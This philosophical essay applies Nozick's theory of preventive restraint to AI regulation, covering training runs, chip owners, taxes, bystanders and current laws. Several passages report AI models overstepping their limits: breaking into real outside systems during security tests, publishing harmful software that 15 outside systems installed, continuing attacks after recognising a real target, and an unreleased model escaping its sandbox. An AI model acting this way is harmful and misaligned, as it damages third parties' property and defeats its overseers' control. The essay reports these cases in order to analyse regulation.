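The usual doctrine allows country X to strike first if country Y is about to attack it, or has announced that it will attack once its army is ready. Nozick accepts this in *Hard Thoughts About Warfare*, his review in Reason of a book by Michael Walzer, agreeing that a threat of imminent aggressive war can justify a pre-emptive attack. But the doctrine does not let X go to war merely because Y is growing stronger and might attack some day, as countries sometimes do.

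Nozick argues that the difference between the cases doesn't depend on an attack being much more likely in the first, because it remains when the probabilities are equal. Suppose neutral experts put the chance that Y, the growing country, will attack within ten years at 20%. X may not strike. Now suppose Y's scientists have built a device that has a 20% chance of conquering X and otherwise does nothing. Y is committed to using it within a week, and the countdown has begun. X may now attack, or threaten to attack unless Y dismantles the device within two days. Nozick thinks X could defend itself even if Y were spinning a roulette wheel that had a 2.5% chance of inflicting the damage of a war.

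With the device, Y has already done everything it needs to, and if X falls, its fall will be something Y did. With the army, nothing happens to X unless Y makes another significant decision, and the new tanks only make that decision more likely. Nozick adds in a footnote that a process may still be like the device even if its owner has to reaffirm an old decision along the way. Y could stop the countdown on any day, but letting it run is not a new decision to attack.

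### Which decision a state may forbid

Nozick considers several rules that would draw this line. From the strictest limit on the state to the loosest, they are:

1. A state may prohibit only letting the last clear chance to reverse the last wrong decision go by.
2. A state may prohibit only the last wrong decision necessary to produce the harm.
3. A state may prohibit any wrong decision and any action on it, as well as dangerous actions that need no further wrong decision.

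Suppose a man decides on Monday to poison his aunt, buys the poison on Tuesday and puts it in her tea on Wednesday. Under the first rule, others may not stop him until he lets her lift the cup. Under the second, they may stop him when he reaches for her tea. Under the third, they may stop him at the shop on Tuesday, because he is acting on a wrong decision he has already made. None of the three rules allows others to stop a second man who buys the same poison for rats, even if having it in the house makes him more likely to murder his own aunt one day.

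Even the third rule prevents the strongest agency from forbidding people to join a rival, so Nozick sees no need to choose among the three. The choice matters more to the officials, because the first two rules are useful only when people can tell that the last wrong decision, or the last chance to reverse it, has come. That is easy with a teacup, but a company's staff might lose control of an AI system without noticing. Only the third rule gives officials a margin for error.

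### Waiting until it is too late

Nozick considers a serious objection to all these rules. If one group lets another build up its strength, it may be too weak to stop the second group by the time that group does something wrong, so it seems unreasonable to ask the first group to hold back now. Nozick replies that if the early stages of the buildup don't commit the second group to any later wrong, and that group has good reasons for them, it is "not absurd" to hold that others may not interfere, even though holding back will leave them weaker.

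This is plausible for rival protection agencies. The weaker group would be worse off, but its members would be alive and could look for allies, bargain or move away. Traditional restrictions on war have a similar basis. McMahan suggests in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that waiting for an armed attack may once have seemed reasonable partly because a state could often still defend itself successfully afterwards.

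If the later stage would leave no one alive, this support disappears. Warren imagines a Professor Evil, who designs a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. Suppose he built it out of curiosity and has no intention of using it. Nozick's rules forbid anyone to take it from him because of what he might later decide. If he changes his mind, others become entitled to stop him only about a second before they cease to exist.

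Nozick could consistently accept this result, because a man who has not decided to do wrong has wronged nobody, however powerful his machine is. But I doubt that many people, including libertarians, would accept it. Anyone who would take the machine away needs another justification, either an exception for catastrophe, which is how Warren classifies the case, or an argument that a state may sometimes restrict people who have done nothing wrong.

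Intervention is easier to justify with real machines, because the professor might sit on the button by accident, without making a wrong decision. If that is likely enough, the third rule lets the state act while his intentions are still good.

The objection is also weaker than it first appears when applied to the earliest stages of AI development. A country that builds up its army may become too strong to resist, but a state can easily overpower a company with a warehouse full of chips. Officials can therefore wait until the company begins something dangerous, provided they can see it begin and they act while the AI system can still be stopped.

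### Whether an AI system makes a further decision

The directors might try to use Nozick's test in their defence. They could say that training a system kills nobody, and that people would die only if the system later chose to kill them, which would be a further wrong decision.

Nozick's own statement of the test gives the directors little help. He asks whether an act would still be wrong if the agent were "fixed unalterably against the further wrong decision". A country that could never decide to attack would be harmless, however many tanks it had, but directors who could never decide to hurt anyone might still lose control of the AI system they had built. The later decisions that protect an agent from interference are the agent's own, and the system's choice is not a decision for the directors to make.

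Harm without a further human decision has already happened on a small scale. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed four incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. The testers had given each model a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left it connected. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, without further human instructions. In the worst case, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, although nobody at the company had decided to attack them.

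These incidents are evidence of how harm can come about, but not of how large it could be. The testers had asked for a simulated attack, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

In the company's later experiments, the models behaved rather like Nozick's roulette wheel. One model stopped attacking when it identified its target as real, but it usually carried on when researchers re-ran the episode from earlier points. In a simulated version of another incident, the model responsible for the worst case took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Someone who starts such a run sets off a process that has some probability of doing harm, and has no further decisions to make.

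Unlike a roulette wheel, though, the models sometimes responded to reasons. One went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. But even if an AI system really does make decisions, other people's decisions do not always relieve the person who acted first of responsibility. Nozick groups a commander's order with the device, although soldiers have to obey the order before anyone dies. He also rejects the idea that each wrong carries a fixed amount of responsibility, so that blaming the person who did it leaves less for the person who talked him into it. Two people who murder a third together may each receive the full punishment.

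Unlike the commander and the persuader in those examples, the directors do not want the wrong to happen. A closer comparison is a general who strictly orders his undisciplined army not to loot, then marches it past a village. Any looting would be the soldiers' choice. But if looting is likely enough, surely the villagers may block the road.

The directors' best reply is to compare themselves with the murderer's mother in McMahan's example. Nobody may forbid people from having children on the grounds that a child might grow up to kill. But a grown man belongs to himself, whereas the directors claim to own the system and run it for profit. A libertarian cannot accept that the system is both their property and an independent person, since libertarians think nobody can own another person. If the system is property, its actions are a result of what the directors did. If it is a person, they had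 no right to put it to work without its consent.

### From buying chips to publishing a model

Chips harm nobody until someone uses them, and companies buy them to forecast the weather as well as to train AI. Buying chips is like country Y's growing stronger, so a state may not restrict purchases merely because they make a dangerous training run more likely. But if a company has already decided on a run that is too risky to permit and is buying the chips for it, then under the third rule the purchase is like the first man's trip to the shop for poison. Officials may block that sale but may not ration chips for everyone else.

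A researcher who finds a more efficient way to train systems has also hurt nobody, and other people must decide what to do with it. But research at AI companies often involves running experimental systems. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, developers should keep models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) even during research. An experiment with a capable system can go wrong without anyone making another wrong decision, so under the test it counts the same as training.

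Training is harder to classify. If the computers are completely isolated, training produces a file of numbers that someone still has to put to use. Suppose the system has a 0.01% chance of escaping during training and killing everyone, and a 2% chance of killing everyone if the company later uses it. Only the 0.01% counts against the training run, because the 2% depends on the later decision to use the system, which officials can forbid at that point. They may stop the run earlier if the company has already committed to using the system whatever the tests show, or if they would be unable to prevent its use later.

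But many training runs are not so isolated. In reinforcement learning, a system practises tasks, receives rewards for success, and may run code and use other software as it practises. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, and warns that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. OpenAI's later post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. So at least one leading developer regards training as dangerous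 even before anyone has decided to use the resulting model.

A company might also use a deadly system by honest mistake, after tests that failed to reveal the danger. Nozick sometimes describes the later step as a decision "to commit wrong" and sometimes just as a significant new decision. The difference doesn't matter for armies, because starting an aggressive war is wrong, but it matters a great deal for accidents. If only a malicious decision broke the connection between an earlier act and the later harm, even selling chips would count as a dangerous act, because well-meaning buyers could cause a disaster with them. It is more sensible to count using a system as wrong whenever the risk is too great, whatever the motive. The state may then forbid that use, but not the sale of chips or isolated training runs.

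Internal use begins when staff put the finished system to work, perhaps writing the company's software for hours at a time. From then on, it can do harm without anyone making another decision. The staff can still switch it off, but Y could also halt its countdown. Supervision can make harm less likely. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and for the most serious alarms it expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the remaining risk is above the limit, the state may forbid internal use without waiting for the company to offer the system to the public.

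Public release adds another danger, since customers may ask the system to help them hurt people. Nozick's rules concern what an agent might later do himself, and he deliberately leaves open when a state may forbid someone to make other people's crimes easier. His example is publishing the plans of a bank's alarm system. This does no harm unless someone decides to rob the bank, so a principle protecting every act that is harmless without a further decision to do wrong would protect it. He thinks the strongest candidates for prohibition are acts whose only possible purpose is to help wrongdoers, but he doubts any exist, since one can always imagine an eccentric with an innocent purpose. AI systems have many innocent uses, so if the only danger were criminal customers, a strict follower of Nozick would punish the criminals and leave the company alone.

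The comparison with bank alarms applies most directly to publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model. A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can withdraw that access, but it cannot take back weights it has published. For criminals, the weights are like the alarm plans, except that a bank can change its alarm after the plans are published.

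Alarm plans do harm only if someone decides to rob the bank, but an AI model could do harm without a wrong decision by the person using it. If a model is liable to escape control and kill people when somebody runs it to do their accounts, publishing it is like starting the device and throwing away the switch. The same company may therefore be free to publish a model that would kill people only if a murderer used it, but not one that could kill people no matter who used it. This result is uncomfortable because people would die in either case, and a state that found it intolerable would have to go beyond Nozick's rules to avoid it.

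### Preventive restraint

Nozick returns to the test when he discusses preventive detention, the imprisonment of people because they seem unusually likely to commit crimes. He widens the idea to *preventive restraint*, any restriction a state puts on people to reduce the risk that they will violate others' rights. His examples include weekly reports to an official, bans on being in certain places at certain hours, and gun control.

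For Nozick, restraining someone in advance is illegitimate if the harm depends on a wrong decision that the person has not yet made. He does not object to all prevention. A state that forbids victims to punish criminals themselves also acts in advance, since some victims would have punished the right person fairly, and anyone who accepts a legal system with that rule has accepted a form of prevention. Restraint may be legitimate if we regard someone as unable to decide, as a mechanism already running that will or may do wrong. This description rarely fits people, whom Nozick was writing about, but it fits an AI system much better once somebody has set it to work unsupervised.

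Nozick's test rules out locking up teenagers to prevent crime, because the feared crimes depend on decisions the teenagers have not made. Rothbard uses this example in Mises Daily to argue that preventive restraint has "no stopping point". Nozick allows a state to act earlier than Rothbard would, but only against people who have made a wrong decision or begun something dangerous.

The test also implies that, in AI regulation, a mild rule can be harder to justify than a severe one. A duty to register large purchases of chips resembles the weekly report to an official, and it would fall on buyers who have not decided to do anything wrong, whereas a ban on a training run falls only on those who are about to do something too dangerous. The same reasoning applies to the British Prime Minister's Office's call for developers to report incidents and accept independent checks. Letting a developer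 continue under inspection is a milder way to deal with the threat if its systems are dangerous enough for the state to forbid, but otherwise the inspections need some other justification. Without a register, however, officials may be entitled to stop a run that they have no means of discovering.

Even where restraint is legitimate, the state owes compensation, as it does to a person with epilepsy whom it bars from driving. Nozick thinks that compensating someone it detains might require a fenced area with resort hotels, so pleasant that other people try to get sent there. Rothbard calls the suggestion grotesque, but Nozick uses it to show defenders of preventive detention what they would have to pay for, not as a proposal. He concludes that there is little scope, if any, for legitimate restraint of this kind.

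Nozick also asks why the state should not hire dangerous people to accept the restrictions. One difficulty is that each person is the only seller of his own restraint and can ask an enormous price. But if the aim is only to bring the total danger below a threshold, the state does not need to restrain everyone, and the candidates have some reason to undercut each other. In the case of the ten developers, where the limit on risk leaves room for only two training runs, the state could pay the eight that ask the least to stand down and let the other two go ahead. No single company could then hold out for an enormous price, though three acting together could, because the state needs eight to stand down.

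## Restricting people who threaten no one

A state that cannot afford to pay companies to stop development has to force them, and some of those companies would never have hurt anyone. The argument that a dangerous builder loses his protection does not apply to those harmless companies, to people who own computer chips, to taxpayers who pay for inspectors, or to people near a building when officials act against it. None of them is like the murderer Ruth may shoot, and some may be like the sixth person, whom she may not shoot.

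### Ten developers

Suppose one of ten developers will build an AI system that kills everyone, and the other nine will build harmless systems. Nobody can tell which developer is dangerous, not even its own staff, so the state bans all ten from training AI systems. Whether the ban wrongs the nine depends on whether rights are determined by the available evidence or by the facts.

On an *evidence-based* account, an act violates a right if the evidence available at the time makes serious harm too likely. Each developer has a 10% chance of being the one whose AI kills everyone, so each imposes a 10% risk of death on every living person, a thousand times what HSE tolerates in a year. No developer has a right to do that, so the state doesn't wrong them by stopping them. This justification doesn't depend on minimizing rights violations or on an exception for catastrophes.

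On a *fact-based* account, an act violates a right only if it will actually cause the harm. Nine of the developers were never going to harm anyone, so they were at liberty to train their systems and had a claim that officials not stop them. The ban infringes all nine claims. To defend it, the officials must weigh these infringements against the lives the ban might save. Suppose each developer employs 1,000 people. Banning any one developer has a 90% chance of interrupting 1,000 harmless careers and a 10% chance of saving eight billion lives. In expectation, it interrupts 900 harmless careers and saves 800 million lives, so a utilitarian of rights would approve unless interrupting a career is about 890,000 times as bad as a killing. Someone who holds rights to be side constraints must reject the ban or appeal to an exception for catastrophe.

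The evidence-based account avoids the paradox, but it makes a developer's rights depend on how many rivals it has. Suppose the cut-off is a 1% risk of death, and one developer in a thousand, rather than one in ten, has a fatal system. Each developer then imposes a risk of only 0.1%, so all thousand have a right to continue, including the one with the fatal system, even though everyone is still certain to die.

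It also matters whose evidence counts. Suppose one of the nine companies has run tests that prove its system safe, but cannot share them without revealing how the system works. The company's evidence shows that it endangers nobody, but on the officials' evidence it still imposes a 10% risk. If the officials' evidence decides, the company loses a right because of what the officials don't know. The same is true of an innocent man when someone has planted a bloody knife in his car. A court may convict him on excellent evidence, yet most people think it owes him something when the truth comes out.

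The fact-based account explains the planted knife better but has trouble with Russian roulette. Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet at a stranger, and the next chamber happens to be empty. If only the facts count, he is not about to kill her, so a police officer who shoots him to save her seems to violate his rights, which hardly anyone believes. A defender could say that the man violates a different right by terrorizing her, but developers who quietly train a system and mean well do not terrorize anybody. The account also cannot guide officials, because they may stop the fatal developer and must leave the other nine alone, but cannot tell them apart.

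In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick combines the two accounts by making rights violations depend on the facts and permissibility depend on what the person acting knows. He proposes that if an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition holds, then a person who does not know that it holds may not do the act. In the case he has in mind, someone who punishes a thief without knowing that the thief is guilty acts impermissibly, but does not violate the thief's rights, because the thief is guilty.

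Under this rule, if banning a developer violates its rights unless its system would be fatal, officials who do not know which system is fatal may not stop any of the ten developers, including the one whose system will kill them. But if a developer only has to impose too great a risk, the officials know that all ten do and may ban them all. Nozick's rule therefore cannot settle the case without an answer to whether imposing a risk of death violates a right, which he left open.

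Thomson's case of the locked box suggests a compromise in which the officials justifiably infringe the rights of the nine and owe them compensation afterwards. The rescuers in her case know whose box they broke, but if the ban works, nobody builds the fatal system and nobody finds out which developer would have built it. The state would therefore have to pay all ten, perhaps nine-tenths of what each lost, including the company that would have killed everyone. That is odd but not unfair, since each company was equally likely to be innocent.

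### Owners of chips

An international ban would restrict many more people than the staff of ten developers. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2026) defends a treaty that would gather the specialised chips used to train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres, where people could use them only under international supervision. He expects a machine much smarter than people to kill everyone, because nobody knows how to control one and there may be no second attempt.

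Most of his politics would suit a libertarian. If a product endangers only customers who know what they are buying, he would leave the decision to them and the company. If it harms people nearby, he would let cities and countries try different laws. But if it kills people on the other side of the planet, he thinks governments have to regulate it by treaty. He thinks a ban in one country would fail because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people anywhere, and that shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death.

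Most owners of these chips will never train a dangerous system, and an evidence-based account gives a much weaker justification for restricting them than for banning the ten developers. Suppose one of 5,000 organisations that own large numbers of chips will use them to train the fatal system. Each owner then has a 0.02% chance of being that one, far below a 1% cut-off. That chance is above HSE's yearly limit, but Nozick's test of later decisions also protects an owner who has not decided to do anything wrong. So the treaty infringes the rights of nearly all the owners, and the risk each one poses does not justify the infringement.

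Minimizing rights violations would easily justify inspecting people who threaten no one, but inspections can also be arranged without infringing anyone's rights. A chip maker may sell only to buyers who agree to inspections, and those buyers cannot then complain that an inspection violates their rights. Many would probably agree, because customers want more AI chips than Nvidia, the leading maker, can supply. But a less careful maker could offer the same chips without requiring inspections. A state that forced every maker to require them would again be restricting people who had done nothing wrong.

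Road checks are a useful comparison. If one driver in a hundred is drunk, police who stop every car delay 99 sober people to catch one drunk driver. A libertarian can accept this if the road's owner makes the stops a condition of driving there. But chips usually sit on their owners' premises, where an inspector who enters without permission is trespassing. Nozick's rule about knowledge gives officials a strong reason to inspect before they ban anything, since they may not act in ignorance, but it does not give them a right to enter.

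Researchers who need a licence for their experiments are in much the same position as chip owners. A state that may forbid a dangerous experiment may instead require a licence for it, but requiring one for a harmless experiment means that a scientist must ask permission to use her own equipment. The infringement may amount to only an afternoon of paperwork, but it cannot be justified as protecting others from her, because she poses no danger to them.

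### Force that people can predict

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his treaty relies on force. He recalls that as a child he read the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's explanation that people who do not pay taxes are fined, those who do not pay the fine go to jail, and guards shoot those who try to escape. He first drew the libertarian lesson that all government is violence. He now distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid from force that they cannot. In a well-run state, only a few authorities threaten force, and people can avoid it by learning and obeying their rules, whereas vigilantes might attack anyone at any time. He wants Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to fear only laws that apply to everybody.

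This is a real difference, and Nozick's discussion of compensation helps to explain it. Nozick asks why a society should forbid assaults if the attacker pays for the damage. Part of his answer is that people would dread having an arm broken even if they were sure of full payment, and those who were never attacked would receive no compensation for their fear. A published ban on training dangerous systems causes no such general fear, since anyone who does not want to train one can ignore it.

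But a highwayman who posted his charges at the start of the road would still infringe travellers' rights, even though they could predict what he would take and avoid him by staying at home. Yudkowsky concedes that predictable force can be terribly unjust, as when a lord takes two-thirds of a peasant's harvest. His distinction is a good reason to prefer officials to vigilantes, but it does not show that restricting the nine harmless developers infringes none of their rights.

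One reader of the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but saw no argument for identifying it with the state. The reader wrote that the English Parliament's force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms that the king was breaking, not because it was already part of the state. The reader added that many states use force capriciously, for instance through prosecutors' discretion over whom to charge. The treaty's main idea is unaffected, since a state that breaks its own rules is not using predictable force. But a state has the advantage Yudkowsky claims for it only if it follows its own rules, and a vaguely worded ban would lose much of that advantage.

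### Taxpayers

Taxes pay inspectors' salaries, and the taxpayers threaten no one. Nozick thinks taxing earnings from labour is on a par with forced labour, because it takes the proceeds of hours a person has worked. On this view, a tax to prevent extinction infringes the rights of everyone who pays it unwillingly.

Officials who defend the tax by pointing to the killings it prevents are reasoning as utilitarians of rights, who aim to minimize total rights violations. Suppose an inspectorate costs $1.5 billion, paid for by 150 million taxpayers at $10 each, and removes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. It prevents 8,000 expected deaths at about $190,000 each, a small fraction of the value regulators place on a life, so a utilitarian of rights would support the tax. In Nozick's theory, however, the size of the total is not a reason to take anyone's $10.

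The officials might say instead that taxpayers owe the money because they benefit from the protection. Nozick rejects this kind of argument with an example. Your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each adult a day to entertain the others with records, stories and jokes. You have enjoyed listening all year when your day comes. Nozick thinks you need not give up the day, because people cannot put you under an obligation by giving you something you did not ask for. Protection from extinction is worth far more than a year of entertainment, but his objection does not depend on the size of the benefit.

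His theory does allow some compulsory payments. He thinks taxpayers owe compensation to a person with epilepsy who is barred from driving. If they also owe it to some of the people a ban restricts, a tax that collects it only makes them pay a debt. Such a tax could compensate a researcher who loses her living, but it could not fund an inspector's salary.

The developers could pay the salaries. On the evidence-based account, all ten impose a risk they have no right to impose, so it seems fair for them to pay for its removal, much as a factory owner might pay to clean up his lead dust. On the fact-based account, nine of the ten would be paying for a danger someone else created.

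### People in the way

Nozick calls people *innocent shields* if they threaten no one but are positioned so that the only way to stop a threat will hurt them. His example is innocent people whom an aggressor has strapped to the front of his tanks. He asks whether a defender may knowingly injure them and whether they may fight back. He says he is avoiding these questions, but that anyone who makes non-aggression central to morality must answer them at some point.

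Yudkowsky's treaty could create innocent shields. He imagines that North Korea steals chips and builds an unsupervised data centre. He argues that the United States and China should plainly tell its government to shut the data centre down, and should destroy it with conventional weapons if diplomacy fails. Suppose a cleaner is in the building when the missile hits. She had no part in building the data centre or in any decision about it, so on either account of rights she keeps her claim not to be killed, and the strike would infringe that claim.

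Many deontologists would permit the strike because they distinguish harm that people intend from harm that they merely foresee. Officials who murdered an engineer's child to frighten him would be using the child as a means, whereas the cleaner's death in the bombing of the data centre would not help them. The *doctrine of double effect* permits foreseen harm of this kind when it is proportionate to the good achieved.

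Libertarians cannot easily adopt this doctrine, because it would excuse many of the acts they want the law to stop. A factory owner whose lead dust poisons his neighbours does not intend to poison them either. If it is enough that the harm is unintended and the benefits are large, he may keep poisoning them to make cheap batteries. A libertarian who says he must stop, because his neighbours own their bodies regardless of his intentions, has to apply the same reasoning to the cleaner.

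But if the cleaner's right makes the strike impermissible, any developer can protect itself by putting an innocent person in the way. If it opened a nursery on the ground floor, officials would have to let the fatal training run finish, and the children would die with everyone else. To permit the strike, a libertarian has to accept that the lives saved outweigh the cleaner's right, either by aiming to minimize rights violations overall or by making an exception for catastrophe.

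Clear warnings would reduce the number of shields. Yudkowsky wants governments to announce in advance what they would do, partly because leaders have started wars after misjudging how others would respond. An announcement would also give the cleaner a chance to leave, but it would not help people whose government orders them to stay, as a regime that wanted shields would.

Other bystanders would lose something without having their rights infringed in this way. Suppose a banned system would have designed a drug that cures a patient's cancer. She may lose her life, which is more than any developer loses. On libertarian principles, though, nobody owes her a drug that does not exist, so the ban infringes no claim of hers to be cured. But if the company had a right to build the system and sell her the drug, the state has also wrongly stopped her from buying it.

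### Four measures

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, restricts people least. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), the law requires developers of the most capable systems to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require audits or set a standard that a model must meet before release. New York and Illinois have similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

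As enacted, the act applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, whether or not the model is dangerous. It imposes the same duties on careful and reckless developers. Like inspections, these duties are easy to justify for a developer whose work the state could have forbidden, but for any other developer they are a small infringement that needs another defence. Whistleblowers may have promised to keep the company's secrets, but the company cannot fairly enforce a promise to conceal a threat to other people's lives, so protecting them does not wrongly interfere with the contract.

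California may go further. In September 2026 its governor ordered state agencies to recommend policies on compulsory independent verification, auditors stationed inside companies, and kill switches. Unlike a duty to publish, stationing auditors would put outsiders on a company's premises without the owner's consent.

Sanders and Casar's bill reaches the widest range of people. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, which the bill defines as characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason objects that the sponsors attribute such abilities to existing models in their press release, so the bill would outlaw AI that companies already run. The bill's criminal penalties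 cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

The objection would matter less on the evidence-based account if each trait were good evidence of danger. The capacity to automate research is plausibly such evidence when a developer lets the system redesign its successors, but it is much weaker evidence against someone who keeps a copy of the system on a disk or bought shares in the company that made it. "Could lead to" is also vague enough to give prosecutors a lot of discretion, which weakens the claim that people can predict and avoid the force used to enforce the law.

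Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that the world may need a pause of several years, until people understand regulation and alignment much better, but he opposes a permanent ban. His position is natural if rights depend on the evidence, because the state may stop a developer today, but the developer could regain the right to continue once somebody shows how to make its system safe. The bill's pause on advanced AI fits this view, but its outright prohibition of superintelligence does not.

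Senator Bernie Sanders's office gives a different reason for the bill, that it holds companies to their word. In 2023, for example, Anthropic said it would pause scaling or delay deployment if its technology outpaced its safeguards. Libertarians take promises seriously, and a developer that had signed a contract to stop could not object when someone enforced it. But announcing a policy on a website does not usually give anyone a right to enforce it, and the announcement could bind only the company that made it.

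The bill has not become law. Cappelletti reported in September that it was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. The Democrats have since won the midterm elections, and Casar now wants a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems.

In November 2026 four nonprofit groups instead asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. No court had ruled and no defendant had responded by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic,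 Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

A libertarian should like the form of this case, in which people who allege a wrong ask a court to stop the wrongdoer. Someone whose computers an AI system broke into has had her property rights infringed on any account. But the plaintiffs say their own injury is that they had to divert resources from other work, and an organisation that chooses to spend its money opposing a danger has not had its property taken. The remedy they want is also broader than the wrong, since stopping every new model would also stop the harmless ones.

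The paper's best evidence comes from the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. He did not say that this meant extinction, and the figure covers AI as a whole. Still, a developer that expects so much danger can hardly complain that officials restrict it out of ignorance. If a developer's rights depend on the evidence, its own estimate counts against it. The nine harmless developers in the example would have no such estimate counting against them if each had good reason to think itself safe.

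| Measure | Status | Harmless people it restricts | Can the risk they pose justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Developers with safe systems, who must publish and report | Only if the evidence made their systems look dangerous |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced, not passed | Builders, owners, funders and users of systems with a listed trait | For some builders, but rarely for owners and funders |
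| Lawsuit against five companies | Filed in November 2026 | Companies whose next models would be safe | Only if the evidence made those models look dangerous |
| Yudkowsky's treaty | Proposal | Nearly all owners of specialised chips, and people near a data centre that governments bomb | Not for most owners, and never for the people nearby |

### How much liberty the rules would take

Yudkowsky thinks his treaty would barely restrict ordinary people. A rule against smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips to build a superintelligence would add little to what they are already forbidden to do, and hardly anyone was planning to smuggle them. This is true, but few people ever print a newspaper either, and a law against printing newspapers would be a serious loss. How serious a restriction is depends partly on what people would have done with the liberty and what others would have gained from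 it.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 treats the liberty as important. It connects computing with property and free expression, and requires any state restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Preventing extinction is as compelling as an interest can be. A ban on a training run that was likely to kill people could probably meet the test, but a rule that took chips from every owner would meet it only if nothing narrower would work. Yudkowsky believes nothing narrower would. The act's practical reach is small because it cannot bind Congress and protects only lawful purposes, which a federal ban would reduce.

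Opponents of regulation also argue that code is speech. American courts have partly agreed. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online without an export licence, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program does when run.

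A paper explaining a new way to train AI systems is clearly speech. A training run on 100,000 chips is conduct, even though it involves code, just as making a bomb is more than reading a recipe aloud. Model weights are harder to classify. People publish and study them like texts, but nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. Weights are valuable mainly because a computer can run them, so they are closer to the DVD program than to the professor's code.

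For some libertarians, the argument about speech adds nothing. Rothbard held that freedom of speech is only a property right, the freedom to say what one likes using one's own paper or hall. On that view, property rights already protect a harmless developer, and calling code speech does not protect a developer who uses his own computers to endanger other people's bodies.

Likewise, the fact that a restriction takes away only a little liberty may not justify it. A libertarian who condemns even the theft of a pin must reject the $10 tax and the researcher's afternoon of paperwork as well as the missile, even if she thinks the missile is far worse. Most people, including many libertarians, would permit the paperwork because it is a small burden and might prevent great harm. But then they accept that preventing enough harm can justify infringing a right, at least a minor one, and they need to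 explain why the same reasoning doesn't also apply to the cleaner.

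## Whether a state should minimize violations, its own included

Officials might reply that the cleaner's right binds private people but that governments follow different rules. Nearly all the cases behind the paradox of deontology concern individuals like Ruth, who comes across five murders and could walk away. A government has already taken charge of dealing with murder, since it defines the crime, decides how hard to pursue murderers and forbids most people to pursue them on their own. Someone could therefore agree that Ruth must not murder the sixth person and still think that a state should minimize the total number of violations, counting both those it commits and those it fails to prevent.

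### Choosing between policies

The best-known argument for this view is about capital punishment. Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, start from a study that found that each execution in the United States prevents about eighteen murders. Many experts reject such findings, and Sunstein and Vermeule do not vouch for them. They ask what would follow if the findings were true, and reason roughly as follows:

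1. A government always has some policy on murder. Suppose it must choose between Package A, which contains prison sentences and programmes for released prisoners, and Package B, which contains the same measures plus the death penalty.
2. Choosing A is as much an act as choosing B, even if it only means leaving old laws in place.
3. If more people will die under A, a government that chooses A is choosing those extra deaths.
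4. People usually judge someone who does harm more harshly than someone who fails to help, but the reasons for this do not apply to governments.
5. So a government must count the murders it fails to prevent together with the executions it carries out, and it ought to choose B if fewer people will die.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. One reason to be lenient with people who fail to help is that a duty to help everyone would leave them little freedom. Officials cannot make this objection when citizens ask them to act against rape or domestic violence. Sunstein and Vermeule imagine an absolute monarch who defines murder, limits self-defence and sets the penalties. When her subjects kill each other, she claims a private person's liberty not to get involved. Sunstein and Vermeule call this claim farcical because her rules help to determine how many people die.

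If they are right, officials who let a company train a dangerous system have also chosen a policy and must answer for the people the system kills. A libertarian may be able to defend a ban on that company without this argument. The argument would also let officials take a taxpayer's $10, search a harmless owner's data centre and bomb the building with a cleaner inside, whenever doing so lowered the total number of violations.

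It seems to justify worse things too. Suppose that framing one innocent person for murder would deter eighteen real murders. Sunstein and Vermeule answer that a government could do this only in secret, that the secret would come out, and that punishing the innocent weakens the threat to the guilty. These are good reasons not to hold show trials regularly, but weaker reasons not to hold one. Sunstein and Vermeule admit that they are "not sure" how to handle a case in which killing an innocent person is the only way to save eighteen others. *Killing in Good Conscience*, a reply to them, argues that their logic would justify any injustice by a state that promised fewer injustices overall.

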